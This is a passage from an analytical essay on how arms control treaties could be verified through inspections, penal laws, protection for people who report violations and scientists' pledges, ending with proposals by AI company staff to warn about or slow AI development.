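None of these filters can settle whether a building contains a weapon, so somebody has to go and look. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* gives each member the right to request an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, or in any other place under its control. The procedure is meant to be fast:

1. The accusing state sends a request to the convention's Executive Council and the head of the inspectorate, with the information behind its suspicion.
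2. The inspectorate gives the accused state at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border or airport.
3. The council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection. This takes a three-quarter majority of all its members, who must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.
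4. The accused state must give access and make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. It may protect secrets unrelated to the convention and propose alternatives to full access.
5. The inspectors report what they found and how well the state cooperated. The council then considers whether the state broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right.

The voting rule is a strength because the inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. A state cannot avoid inspection by getting the council to delay, whereas Soviet officials stalled by negotiating for months over the 1991 visits.

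Yet no member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. The United States spent years accusing Iran of violations without asking for one. There had still been no request when *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) discussed using the procedure after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma. In July 2025 Ukraine asked the inspectorate to help set up a new independent mechanism to investigate the use of chemical weapons on Ukrainian territory, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use*. This was not a request for a challenge inspection inside Russia.

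The rules may explain this reluctance. The accuser must hand over evidence that may expose an informant or a method of spying. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused state has moved the weapons, the accuser has given its rival a useful clean report. If the council decides that the request was abusive, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the costs. A state that demands access to another's laboratories can expect a similar demand in return. After so many years without a request, the first one would look like a very serious accusation, even if the evidence justified only a visit.

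Weapons and sites can go undiscovered when a procedure is not used, as in Syria. More than 100 sites beyond the 26 that the country had declared may have been involved in its chemical weapons programme, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. With the help of a new government that wanted the truth to come out, inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions in 2026, according to *UN hails major breakthrough in efforts to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons legacy* (Guldogan, 2026).

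The greatest weakness of Article IX for an insider is that only states can request an inspection. An engineer could write to the inspectorate with the exact address of a secret plant, but a member government would still have to make the accusation itself and accept the diplomatic consequences.

### Flooding the system

Rotblat saw that a government planning to cheat might flood the authority with false reports to discredit the system. The government could lead inspectors to one harmless warehouse after another until nobody took reports about its country seriously, or keep them busy with accusations against its rivals.

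In the example above, an authority that could carry out 61 inspections would visit every reported state, including 12 that were cheating. Suppose a flood of false reports raises the chance that an innocent state is reported from 5 to 40 per cent. The authority now has reports about 404 states, of which only 3 per cent are cheating. If it picks 61 of them at random, it will visit about two cheating states on average. A second report about the same state hardly helps, because false reports are now so common that two reports raise the probability of cheating only to about 4 per cent.

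Russia may be doing something similar on a smaller scale. FDD's *To Distract From Its Own Violations, Russia Accuses Ukraine Anew* (2025) argues that Moscow keeps making groundless claims about Ukrainian chemical weapons to draw attention away from its own use of such weapons. FDD is an American think tank that campaigns for a hard line against Russia, and it is inferring the motive. The Kyiv Independent reported that in 2024 the inspectorate called both countries' accusations "insufficiently substantiated" and said that neither country had formally requested an investigation.

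Genuine reports can overwhelm inspectors as well. Ukraine told the inspectorate that its defence ministry had reported more than 10,950 cases of Russian forces using munitions with hazardous chemicals between February 2023 and September 2025, about 11 a day. No inspectorate could investigate each one separately, even if all were true.

Refusing anonymous reports would stop some pranksters, but a government can easily find loyal citizens to sign false ones. Inspectors would do better to rank reports by how much they can check before travelling, and to treat reports that share a source as one. Liars would then have to supply details that can be checked. Janabi's details persuaded the analysts, but the route he gave for the lorries was wrong. Two years before the war, the analysts could have seen this in a satellite photograph if they had trusted it.

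## What do treaties require of individual scientists, and do they protect those who report?

Only states can request a challenge inspection, but several treaties are also meant to control what individual scientists do, by requiring governments to forbid or punish work on banned weapons. No arms control treaty in force appears to protect people who report such work.

### Penal clauses

Treaties bind states, so they usually apply to individual scientists through national law. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each member to do whatever is needed to stop people from making, obtaining or keeping biological weapons on its territory or anywhere else it controls. It does not mention criminal law. *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), explains that the necessary measures depend on each country's circumstances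 and legal system. Members that have done little often have ordinary reasons, and CBW Events mentions parliaments with other priorities and governments that lack the resources to enforce their laws.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter. Article VII requires each member to make violations a crime and to apply that law to its own nationals anywhere in the world (Meselson and Robinson 2003, *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons*). A German chemist who helps a foreign government make nerve gas abroad therefore commits a crime under German law. Members must also tell the convention's inspectorate, the OPCW, what they have done to implement the treaty, so other members can see who has not passed a law (VERTIC, *National Implementation Measures*).

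In August 2025 the OPCW (2025) said that 166 of the 193 members had reported laws to carry out the convention. Of these, 130 had laws covering all the "initial measures" that the inspectorate looks for, and 36 had laws covering some of them. The other 27 members had passed no law or had not sent in the information. The OPCW (2019) had counted 119 members with complete laws six years earlier, so the number had grown by fewer than two a year. At that pace, the remaining 63 members would not all have complete laws until about 2060. The figures depend on what governments report, which is sometimes inconsistent, and they do not show whether anyone enforces the laws.

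The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate to keep a similar count. Meselson and Robinson wrote in 2003 that only a minority of states had passed criminal laws against these weapons. The treaties on nuclear tests (1996), landmines (1997) and nuclear weapons (2017) also make members responsible for what people do on their territory. Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) places related duties on every state, including those outside the treaties. According to CBW Events, it is meant to keep the materials for such weapons away from people who might use them for terrorism.

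Penal clauses suit that purpose well. If a cult makes nerve gas or an exporter sells the ingredients, the police can investigate as they would any other crime, and a suspicious colleague can call them.

### When the state breaks the treaty

A government that orders a violation also controls the prosecutors. From 1975 Article IV obliged the Soviet Union to prohibit exactly what Biopreparat was doing, but the Soviet government was paying for that work, so an employee who went to the police would have been reporting it to the government responsible. Meselson and Robinson (1998) noted in *International Criminalization of Chemical and Biological Weapons* that the two conventions provide no remedy when an offender is in a country that cannot prosecute, chooses not to, or is "complicit with the offender".

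A penal clause can even discourage reporting. Most insiders have taken part in the work, so reporting it usually means confessing to a crime. Senior managers such as Pasechnik have the best evidence but also the most to confess. Governments could avoid this by promising not to prosecute people who come forward, but neither convention requires them to.

The clauses are still useful when officials act without their leaders' knowledge, as Szilard's "overzealous subordinates" did, because leaders who want to keep the treaty can prosecute them. A scientist can also cite the law to refuse an assignment, but only if he or she knows about the law. Biopreparat's scientists said they did not.

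### Trying offenders abroad

One way round a complicit government is to let other countries prosecute. Crawford, Dugard and colleagues (1998), in *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons*, proposed a treaty that would make work on these weapons an international crime, like piracy or hijacking. The drafters were three law professors and the two directors of the Harvard Sussex Program, Matthew Meselson and Julian Robinson, whose research project on chemical and biological weapons gave the draft its usual name. It would work as follows:

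1. Anyone who knowingly develops, produces, stockpiles, transfers or uses a biological or chemical weapon commits an offence. So does anyone who builds a factory for such weapons, or who orders or helps others to do any of these things.
2. Each member gives its courts power to try any suspect on its territory, whatever the person's nationality and wherever the offence took place.
3. A member that learns a suspect may be in the country must investigate, and must detain the suspect if the facts justify it.
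4. It must then either extradite the suspect or pass the case to its own prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever".

Suspects could not defend themselves by saying they had followed official orders, but they could argue that they had reasonably believed the work was lawful. Many of Biopreparat's employees might have used this defence, because their managers had told them they were working on protection against biological attack.

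Treaties on hijacking, hostage-taking and torture already require states to prosecute or extradite suspects. Britain, for example, relied on the 1984 torture treaty to claim jurisdiction when Spain asked it to extradite Augusto Pinochet, the former Chilean president (Meselson and Robinson, 2003). Two agreements from 1998 came close to covering biological and chemical weapons but left out most secret state programmes. A convention on terrorist bombings exempted armed forces on official duty, and the statute of the International Criminal Court covered the use of biological and chemical weapons but not their development or production.

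Under the Harvard Sussex draft, offenders would risk arrest only when they travelled abroad, but some Soviet weapons scientists did travel. Pasechnik defected while visiting France, and a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons sites in 1991. Under the draft, the United States would have had to investigate any delegate suspected of working on biological weapons, unless the person had diplomatic immunity. The risk of arrest abroad might deter some scientists from such work, but it might also have persuaded Moscow to send nobody, ending the exchange of visits.

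The draft would have given insiders more places to take their evidence. If an insider told any member government that a suspect was in its country, that government would have had to investigate, even if it preferred to keep quiet, as Britain and the United States did about Pasechnik's account. But the draft does not protect people who report, and defectors would often be offenders themselves. Had the treaty been in force in 1989, Britain would have had to refer Pasechnik's case to prosecutors, who could have decided not to charge him. He could not have counted on that when he walked into the embassy in Paris.

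The government he had left could also have demanded his extradition for making biological weapons, and the accusation would have been true. The draft lets a state refuse a request if it has substantial grounds for believing that the real purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions. A court might accept that reporting a violation expresses a political opinion, but the text is unclear on this. An article exempting people who report their own programme would have protected them more reliably.

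The Netherlands presented the draft to a European Union working group in January 2002. That November the British government said it would be ready for the proposal to go forward. Meselson and Robinson thought the General Assembly's legal committee might agree on a text within a year, but the draft never became a treaty. There have been similar proposals for nuclear weapons. In 2009 Mexico proposed making it a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court to use or threaten to use them, and *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* raises the possibility of criminalising their development and production too.

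### The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention

The most detailed protection for people who report violations is in a model treaty that governments have never negotiated. Lawyers, doctors and scientists drafted the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention in 1996 and 1997 to show that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons was feasible. In *Taking the Law Seriously*, Weiss (2011), one of the drafters, calls its system of citizen reporting and protection "a novel contribution to disarmament practice". If he is right, no earlier disarmament treaty had such a system.

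In 2008 the United Nations circulated a revised text at the request of Costa Rica and Malaysia. It puts much of Rotblat's plan into treaty language and, like Clark and Sohn's draft article, combines a duty to report with asylum. People must report any violation to a new Agency for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Members must also publicise the treaty's requirements and include them in staff training, which is close to Bohn's publicity rule.

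| Risk to the person who reports | What the model convention provides | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy laws and employment contracts | The duty to report to the Agency overrides both | Does not cover telling a newspaper |
| Arrest or trial | Immunity for anyone who informs the Agency or a national authority | Possibly only for reports made in good faith |
| Dismissal | Employers may not discriminate against people who report a suspected violation, oppose one or help an investigation | Needs national courts to enforce it |
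| An unjust ruling at home | Appeal to the Agency, whose decision is final | The government may ignore the decision |
| Danger at home | Asylum in every other member state | The person has to get out first |
| Having taken part in the violation | Possible exemption from punishment for people who confess before the Agency learns of it from someone else | The Agency decides, partly according to how serious the violation was |

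The drafters put square brackets around points they had difficulty agreeing on, including the words "in good faith". Removing those words would give immunity even to an informant who lied, as Curveball did. Keeping them would allow a hostile court to decide that an honest engineer had acted in bad faith, though the engineer could appeal to the Agency. Another bracketed provision would let the Agency's council pay for important information, a question on which Szilard and Rotblat had disagreed.

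A third would keep reports confidential until someone faced formal charges, except where investigators needed to share them. An informant may need secrecy most at that point, because the accused will want to know who reported them.

Some of the unbracketed wording also leaves gaps. Immunity covers people who report a "known or suspected" violation, but the right to asylum belongs to a person "reporting a violation". An engineer who honestly but mistakenly reported a violation might therefore have immunity on paper but no right to asylum if the government ignored that immunity. The text also includes a general promise that nobody who reports a suspected violation will lose any rights. Someone in Vanunu's position would have to rely on this promise, because the immunity from arrest does not cover people who go to the press.

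The rule on dismissal closely follows the ban on retaliation in the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which protects employees who oppose discrimination or testify about it. This is a sensible model because an employer can punish staff without involving the police or the courts. A parliament could also adopt the rule on its own, whereas it cannot guarantee its citizens asylum abroad.

Weiss has doubts about the exemption for people who confess, because it would give the Agency a power that normally belongs to prosecutors or judges. It is still one of the most useful provisions, since it deals with the main way penal clauses discourage reporting. Competition authorities make a similar offer to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess. If several people are considering a report, each has a reason to go first. The weakness is that the Agency "may" grant the exemption but does not have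 to, so people would have to confess before knowing whether they would receive it.

Weiss also suggests that requiring every member to pass implementing laws may go too far. In some countries, including France and Germany, treaties can take effect without them. But the requirement seems essential for people who report violations. In Britain a treaty has no force in domestic law until Parliament acts, so an engineer on trial for revealing secrets could not rely on the model convention alone. Ossietzky's case suggests that clear legislation would help elsewhere too.

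The model convention would take effect only after every nuclear-armed state and at least 40 others had ratified it. An engineer in a nuclear-armed state would therefore have no protection under it until the last such state had joined. In December 2009, 124 governments, including those of China, India and Pakistan, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on a nuclear weapons convention. The vote is weak evidence of their views on citizen reporting, which was a small part of one possible text.

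### The "Rotblat clause" of 2017

States had another chance to protect people who report when they met in New York in 2017 to negotiate the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. A United Nations working group that helped prepare the talks had already listed citizen reporting as a possible verification measure. In *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017) proposed a "Rotblat clause" that would require members to pass laws obliging all citizens to report possible violations and protecting those who did.

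The three researchers thought insiders would be especially important for exposing secret research. Their article lists activities that should worry inspectors, including work with computer codes that simulate how materials behave in an explosion. A small team can do this work in an ordinary office, where a satellite can't see it and inspectors looking for uranium may have no reason to visit.

The states did not agree to the clause, and *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* does not explain why. Timing may have been part of the reason, since negotiators had been working from a draft since May and the researchers' working paper for the conference is dated 22 June, about two weeks before the states adopted the treaty. Many questions about verification were also still open. Mian and colleagues suggested leaving the details of dismantling an arsenal until a nuclear-armed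 state wanted to join.

None of the states that adopted the treaty had nuclear weapons, so they had less to lose by accepting the clause than the United States or Russia would. If even these states would not accept it, governments with nuclear secrets are unlikely to be the first to do so. But perhaps few delegations looked at the proposal closely, and members could raise it again at the treaty's first review conference.

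### Secrecy laws

National secrecy laws apply to people who report treaty violations much as they apply to anyone else who reveals a secret, unless a treaty clause overrides them. Prosecutors used such laws against Ossietzky, Vanunu and Mirzayanov. None of their governments had promised in a treaty to protect people who reported forbidden weapons.

A clause that overrides secrecy laws would raise another problem, because insiders often know lawful secrets as well as unlawful ones. The model convention lets members protect confidential information that has nothing to do with the treaty. It does not specify what should happen to an engineer who gives the Agency a document describing both a hidden warhead and a legal radar. A prosecutor could charge the engineer with disclosing the radar and ignore the warhead. A treaty could reduce this risk by letting the Agency, rather than the accused government,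 decide which parts of a report are relevant.

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not require its members to change their secrecy laws to protect people who report violations. A government can pass every penal law the convention requires and still imprison a chemist who tells the OPCW about a secret nerve gas plant. The OPCW would count that government's country among the 130 countries with complete legislation.

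## What have scientists pledged, and have pledges led to reports?

No arms control treaty in force appears to protect scientists who report a violation, but scientists can make their own pledges. Most of these are promises to refuse certain work or to think about its consequences. A few professional codes also ask scientists to report violations, but in vague terms.

Chemists offer to help verify a treaty only if they promise to tell somebody about work on nerve gas. A chemist who simply refuses to make it deprives the programme of one worker, and one who weighs the consequences may refuse too or may decide that the work is justified.

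### Refusing the work

In the late 1980s, biologists and chemists in the United States circulated a pledge not to "knowingly" help develop chemical or biological weapons through their research or teaching. By October 1989 they had collected more than 800 signatures. They planned to present these to the Biological Weapons Convention's 1991 review conference and call for stronger verification. One of their main complaints was that the US Army's budget for biological defence research had quadrupled. That same month, Pasechnik defected and reported a much larger Soviet programme.

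The pledge covered only what people did knowingly. Many of Pasechnik's staff could have signed it honestly, because their managers had told them that the work was defensive. The ethicist Margaret Somerville and the microbiologist Ronald Atlas used stricter wording in a code of ethics for the life sciences. Their code rules out contributing to biological weapons "knowingly or recklessly", which would also cover a scientist who deliberately avoided asking what the work was for.

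A bigger campaign opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defences in space. In 1985, physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois started petitions whose signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to the American Physical Society. The physicists thought that university researchers would lend the programme legitimacy by taking part, and hoped that a public refusal would help turn Congress against it.

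In 1986 the organisers announced that 3,700 university teachers and 2,800 graduate students had signed the boycott pledge, including 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. The Los Angeles Times reported these figures in *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. James Ionson, chief scientist of the Pentagon's SDI office, told the paper that the pledge would have no impact whatsoever and that most of the signers worked in irrelevant fields. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his office also had plenty of applicants. In early 1986 it had 3,000 unsolicited proposals and enough money for only a tenth of them. The boycott would have had to drive away nine in ten applicants before the office ran short, although the office may have lost some of the best.

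The campaign kept growing. John Kogut, one of the Illinois organisers, later counted nearly 7,000 signers at more than 110 departments (Kogut, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*), and The Scientist's *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI* reported that more than 500 British scientists had made a similar promise. These numbers are better evidence of what scientists thought than of what they gave up, because anyone who would never have applied for SDI money gave up nothing by signing. Petitions can also misrepresent opinion, because they leave out people who disagree or prefer not to sign. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, therefore paid for a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Respondents opposed SDI by almost two to one, according to Physics Today (1986), which suggests that the petitions had not badly misrepresented the profession's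 views.

Refusing to take part can also make a violation harder to discover, because it keeps the people with the strongest objections away from the evidence. SDI researchers worked on an X-ray laser weapon, and a speaker at a meeting described in Physics World's *Nobel prize winner calls for ethics oath* said that its failure would never have come to light if scientists had not told Congress. A physicist who had refused all SDI money would have been much less likely to know about that failure. If a pledge persuades the most reluctant staff to stay out of a secret project, the people who remain will be those less likely to report it.

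AI researchers and companies made a promise of this kind in the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), which the Future of Life Institute (2018), an American non-profit, launched in July 2018. Signers say they will "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. By the launch, 2,400 individuals and more than 160 companies and organisations, including Google DeepMind, had signed. The pledge's web page later showed 5,218 signatures.

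When a company signs, its employees have a promise to hold it to, and they may be the first to see it broken. But the pledge does not designate anyone to check compliance or receive their reports. The signers also say they are holding themselves to this standard because there are no international laws against such weapons yet. A company could therefore break the pledge without violating a treaty.

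### Rotblat's oath

Rotblat had wanted reporting to be a legal duty, but the oath he later promoted does not mention it. He wanted scientists to have something like doctors' Hippocratic oath. According to Times Higher Education's *Rotblat pushes for an ethics oath* (1999), he raised the subject in a speech to the World Conference on Science in Hungary, then argued for the oath in the journal *Science* that November. The biologist Lewis Wolpert quotes the text Rotblat proposed, which came from the American branch of Pugwash, the scientists' movement. Rotblat had called for such an oath at the meeting where the X-ray laser came up, and an audience member, Jack Boag, told him that Student Pugwash already had one.

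British Pugwash's *The Student / Young Pugwash Oath* invites people in any science, including the social sciences, to sign it. Students who take the oath promise to work for a better world and not to use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment". They also promise to consider the ethical implications of their work before they act.

The word "intended" is open to interpretation. A weapons designer can say that a weapon is intended to deter an attack, and the scientists at the Soviet Defence Ministry's institutes believed they were defending the motherland. Under the oath, signers are meant to think about the purpose of their work, but they reach their own conclusions. The oath also covers only the signer's own work, so a scientist could keep it fully and say nothing about a forbidden project in the next laboratory. Rotblat may have preferred to leave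 reporting to treaties and national laws, which could protect people who report.

### Codes that mention reporting

Rotblat also thought that learned societies should pay more attention to ethics, as Physics World's *The social conscience of scientists* (1999) reported. Guillemin, a historian of biological weapons, traces the American government's interest in codes of conduct for biology to July 2001, when it withdrew from the talks on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. The government had reason to encourage codes because they did not require foreign inspectors to enter American laboratories.

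The InterAcademy Panel (IAP), a network of national science academies, issued a statement before a meeting of the convention's members in December 2005. In it, IAP (2005) says that scientists who learn of activities that violate the convention should "raise their concerns with appropriate people, authorities and agencies". More than 60 academies endorsed the statement, including those of Russia, China, Israel and the United States.

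The statement comes close to asking scientists to help verify the treaty, but it only offers principles to those who may want to write their own codes, so no individual has promised anything by it. It also leaves each scientist to decide who is "appropriate" to tell. At a secret state institute, the obvious authority may have ordered the work, and the convention has no inspectorate to report to instead.

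Chemists do have an inspectorate, the OPCW, but their code does not mention it as a place to report. Germany proposed ethical guidelines for chemists in 2014, and experts from 24 countries drafted them in The Hague in September 2015 (OPCW's *Report of the Second Workshop on Ethical Guidelines* (2015)). The text, reprinted in OPCW's *The Hague Ethical Guidelines* (2025), says that chemists should report any misuse of chemicals, knowledge, equipment or facilities to "the relevant authorities". The same paragraph says they should protect chemicals against theft and diversion. The relevant authority would be the police if a drum of chemicals were stolen, and could be the OPCW if a chemist discovered a secret government plant. But reporting the plant to the OPCW might break a secrecy law, and the guidelines offer no advice about this.

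The latest of these codes, China and Pakistan's *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2021), covers biologists and contains no duty to report. Under the guidelines, scientists should obey the law, consider the risks at every stage of their research and "work collectively to prevent misuse". An earlier draft, China and Pakistan's *Proposal for the development of a model code of conduct* (2016), would have had academics publicly denounce misconduct in biological research, but the 2021 text omits that sentence.

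Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and the IAP led the work on the final version of the code, which leaves out reporting. The IAP endorsed it even though its own 2005 statement had included reporting. China and Pakistan then urged the convention's more than 180 members to adopt the code (Bugos (2021), in *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines*). The drafters' reasons for leaving out reporting are not public, but drafters who need the support of many governments are unlikely to ask citizens to report those governments.

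| Text | Refuse certain work | Weigh consequences | Report violations | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge against military biological research, 1980s | Yes | No | No | – |
| SDI pledge, 1985–86 | Yes, by refusing funds | No | No | – |
| Student Pugwash oath | Yes, if harm is intended | Yes | No | – |
| IAP statement, 2005 | Yes, if research has only harmful consequences | Yes | Yes | "Appropriate people, authorities and agencies" |
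| Hague guidelines, 2015 | Only in general terms | Only in general terms | Yes | "The relevant authorities" |
| Autonomous weapons pledge, 2018 | Yes | No | No | – |
| Tianjin guidelines, 2021 | Only in general terms | Yes | No | – |

### Do promises change what people do?

As far as the record shows, none of the six people who exposed covert programmes, from Ossietzky to Kamel, acted on a pledge. Their cases do not show whether codes that mention reporting lead to reports, because all six had spoken out by 1995, before those codes were written. A scientist who reported a violation because of such a code would probably do so in confidence and have little reason to explain it publicly later, so there may be reports that outsiders do not know about.

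Psychologists have more evidence about promises to be honest. For *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024), Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play an online tax game. Players earned up to about a pound by sorting numbers and then reported their income. They owed 35 per cent of it in tax, which went to the Red Cross. Players who reported less than they had earned kept more money and faced no penalty.

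People who had taken one of 21 oaths reported 86.2 per cent of their income on average, compared with 82.3 per cent for people who had made no promise. Ten of the oaths had a statistically significant effect, raising the figure by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty* (2025), the published version of the study, gives the same range. With the best oath, the share of players who lied fell from 31.3 to 18.5 per cent.

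The best oath named the exact act, giving honest information when reporting income from the sorting task. An oath stating that misreporting was forbidden did almost as well. Appeals to honour, trust, empathy and character had no clear effect, which is discouraging for an oath about working for a better world. However, no oath did significantly better than a plain promise to be honest once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The experts who proposed the oaths also failed to predict which would work best.

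The effect was small even though players kept or broke their promise within minutes. Players who took an oath just before reporting their income reported 87.4 per cent of it, compared with 85 per cent for those who took it before the sorting task. A student who takes the Pugwash oath may not face a serious test of it for twenty years.

Earlier research is less reassuring than it first looked. A review of 124 results found an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations, but correcting for unpublished studies lowered the estimate to as little as 0.14. The overall effect in the tax game was only 0.09. One famous experiment found that people lie less on a form if they sign it at the top instead of the bottom, but the effect did not appear when researchers repeated the experiment with many more people. Zickfeld and colleagues also mention field studies of tax evasion, exam cheating and insurance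 fraud in which oaths had mixed effects or no effect.

Cheating in a game has little in common with reporting an employer. The average player earned 49 pence and could gain about 17 pence by lying, whereas Mirzayanov lost his job and went to jail. The players had no boss, no colleagues to betray and no secrecy law to break. They also had to report an income, while an insider who has promised to report a violation can break that promise by putting it off. The experiment shows that a few words can slightly change behaviour when people give up only pence by being honest, but it doesn't measure the effect on people who could lose their careers.

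A pledge that only slightly raised people's chance of reporting would not be enough to make a report from a small project likely. On Grimes's lowest estimate, even if a pledge doubled everyone's chance of reporting, the hypothetical project of 200 people over two years would have only about a 0.3 per cent chance of producing a report.

### What a pledge to report could do

A pledge would help much more if even a few signers took it literally. Suppose 57 per cent of those 200 people, the same share as in the physics departments, promised to report a violation. If all 114 signers learned of one and each had a 2 per cent chance of keeping the promise, the chance of at least one report would be about 90 per cent. Managers who knew this would have good reason not to start the project.

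They might also respond by staffing it with people who had not signed. The organisers could make this harder by publishing the number of signers and keeping the names private. But then outsiders would have to trust the organisers' count, and colleagues could not tell who else had signed.

The number of signatures alone might still encourage people to report. Someone who privately objects to a project may not know how many colleagues agree, and Butler and colleagues found that the prospect of approval or disapproval affects whether people report. The SDI petitions showed physicists how many of their colleagues objected. Signers of a pledge to report would learn that others had promised to do the same, though they couldn't be sure the others meant it.

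A pledge can also help people decide before they are under pressure. Once a violation has begun, an insider has to think about pay, friends and the possibility of being wrong, and can always wait another week for better evidence. A useful pledge would therefore specify the violation, the body that should receive the report and perhaps a deadline, but none of the codes specifies all three.

But a signer who has also promised to keep an employer's or government's secrets has made conflicting promises, and the pledge provides no legal defence for revealing those secrets. Keeping the pledge is safest where the law already protects people who report.

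Employers and universities could collect many more signatures by making a pledge compulsory, but those signatures would mean less. The Berkeley physicist Charles Schwartz required students in one of his classes to take an oath, and the university's chancellor formally reprimanded him, according to UC Davis' *Some Pledges for Scientists and Engineers*. During the SDI boycott, Jack Ruina urged caution about pressuring colleagues, although he had deep concerns about SDI himself (Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*). Zickfeld and colleagues let players continue without taking the oath because earlier research suggested that promises work better when people make them freely. Only about 2 per cent declined, but the players had much less to lose than a scientist who promises to report an employer.

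## What has been proposed for AI staff?

Employees of AI companies have asked their employers for permission to speak about risks, and have asked the American government to help slow AI development. Another proposal is for researchers to stop work together. But no group of AI staff appears to have publicly promised to report a company or government that breaks an agreement. The closest proposal to a reporting system is a draft treaty that would protect people who report violations but would not require anyone to report them.

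### Permission to speak

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to assess the risks of their AI models and not to develop or deploy any whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Less than two weeks later, as Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024) reported, a group of current and former employees said that voluntary promises were not enough. In an open letter dated 4 June, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they called on AI companies to commit to four principles:

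1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by withholding financial benefits they had already earned.
2. They would set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. They would let staff raise concerns in public too, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
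4. They would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should try it before going public.

They also wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Voluntary agreements have the same problem, since a company that broke its Seoul promises might not break any law. The four principles would cover an employee who reported such a breach, as well as one who thought a model was dangerous even though the company had kept every promise. This breadth is good for staff, but an outside body deciding whether a company broke an agreement needs more specific information than a concern about risk.

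Eight of the 13 signers had left their companies. Of the five current employees, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name. An OpenAI spokesperson told Computer Weekly that staff already had an anonymous hotline and could raise concerns with managers and the board. These channels are all internal, whereas the signers had asked for a way to reach regulators and independent experts.

### Tools for slowing down

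On 28 July 2026 a much larger group published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the total soon passed 1,200. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

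Nolan (2026) reports in the *Fortune* article *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers did not ask any company to slow down yet. Experts told *Fortune* that no company could credibly slow down alone, and that the companies wanted neutral rules that could bind all of them and be used to verify a slowdown.

Several employers supported the statement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Yet 267 people, nearly a quarter of the first signers, were anonymous in the copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Some may have feared strangers online more than their managers. Still, if so many people wanted anonymity to sign a statement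 that their bosses supported, a pledge to report those bosses would need at least as much secrecy.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the statement played down the danger. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this criticism in his blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* but defends the mild wording as a way to attract more signers. The signers did not specify which verification tools they wanted, or promise to do anything themselves if a company evaded those tools. Reporting by staff could be one such tool, but the statement does not mention it.

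### Stopping work together

A proposal on an online forum, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, would ask much more of researchers. Each would promise to stop work on making AI more capable for at least K months, provided that at least N employees at every frontier AI developer made the same promise. The post leaves K and N open and suggests a survey of which version, if any, researchers would sign. It lists seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research.

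A website would confirm where signers worked and keep their names secret until enough people had signed. Until then, it would publish the number of signers at each company without naming the company. The proposer doubts that anyone can confirm a work email address without some risk to the signer. People who walked out could lose their jobs, and staff on American H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor.

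A shortage of signers at any one developer would stop the pledge from taking effect. If each of the seven had an 80 per cent chance of reaching N, independently of the others, the chance that all seven would reach it would be 21 per cent. Mowshowitz noticed that no leading staff at xAI had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that asked far less of its signers than the pledge would.

A reader of the forum post also suggested that AI progress may depend more on computing resources than on researchers, in which case a walkout would do little to slow it. A walkout would also have the same drawback as the SDI boycott, because the people most worried about the work would no longer be there to see it.

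### A draft treaty that protects people who report

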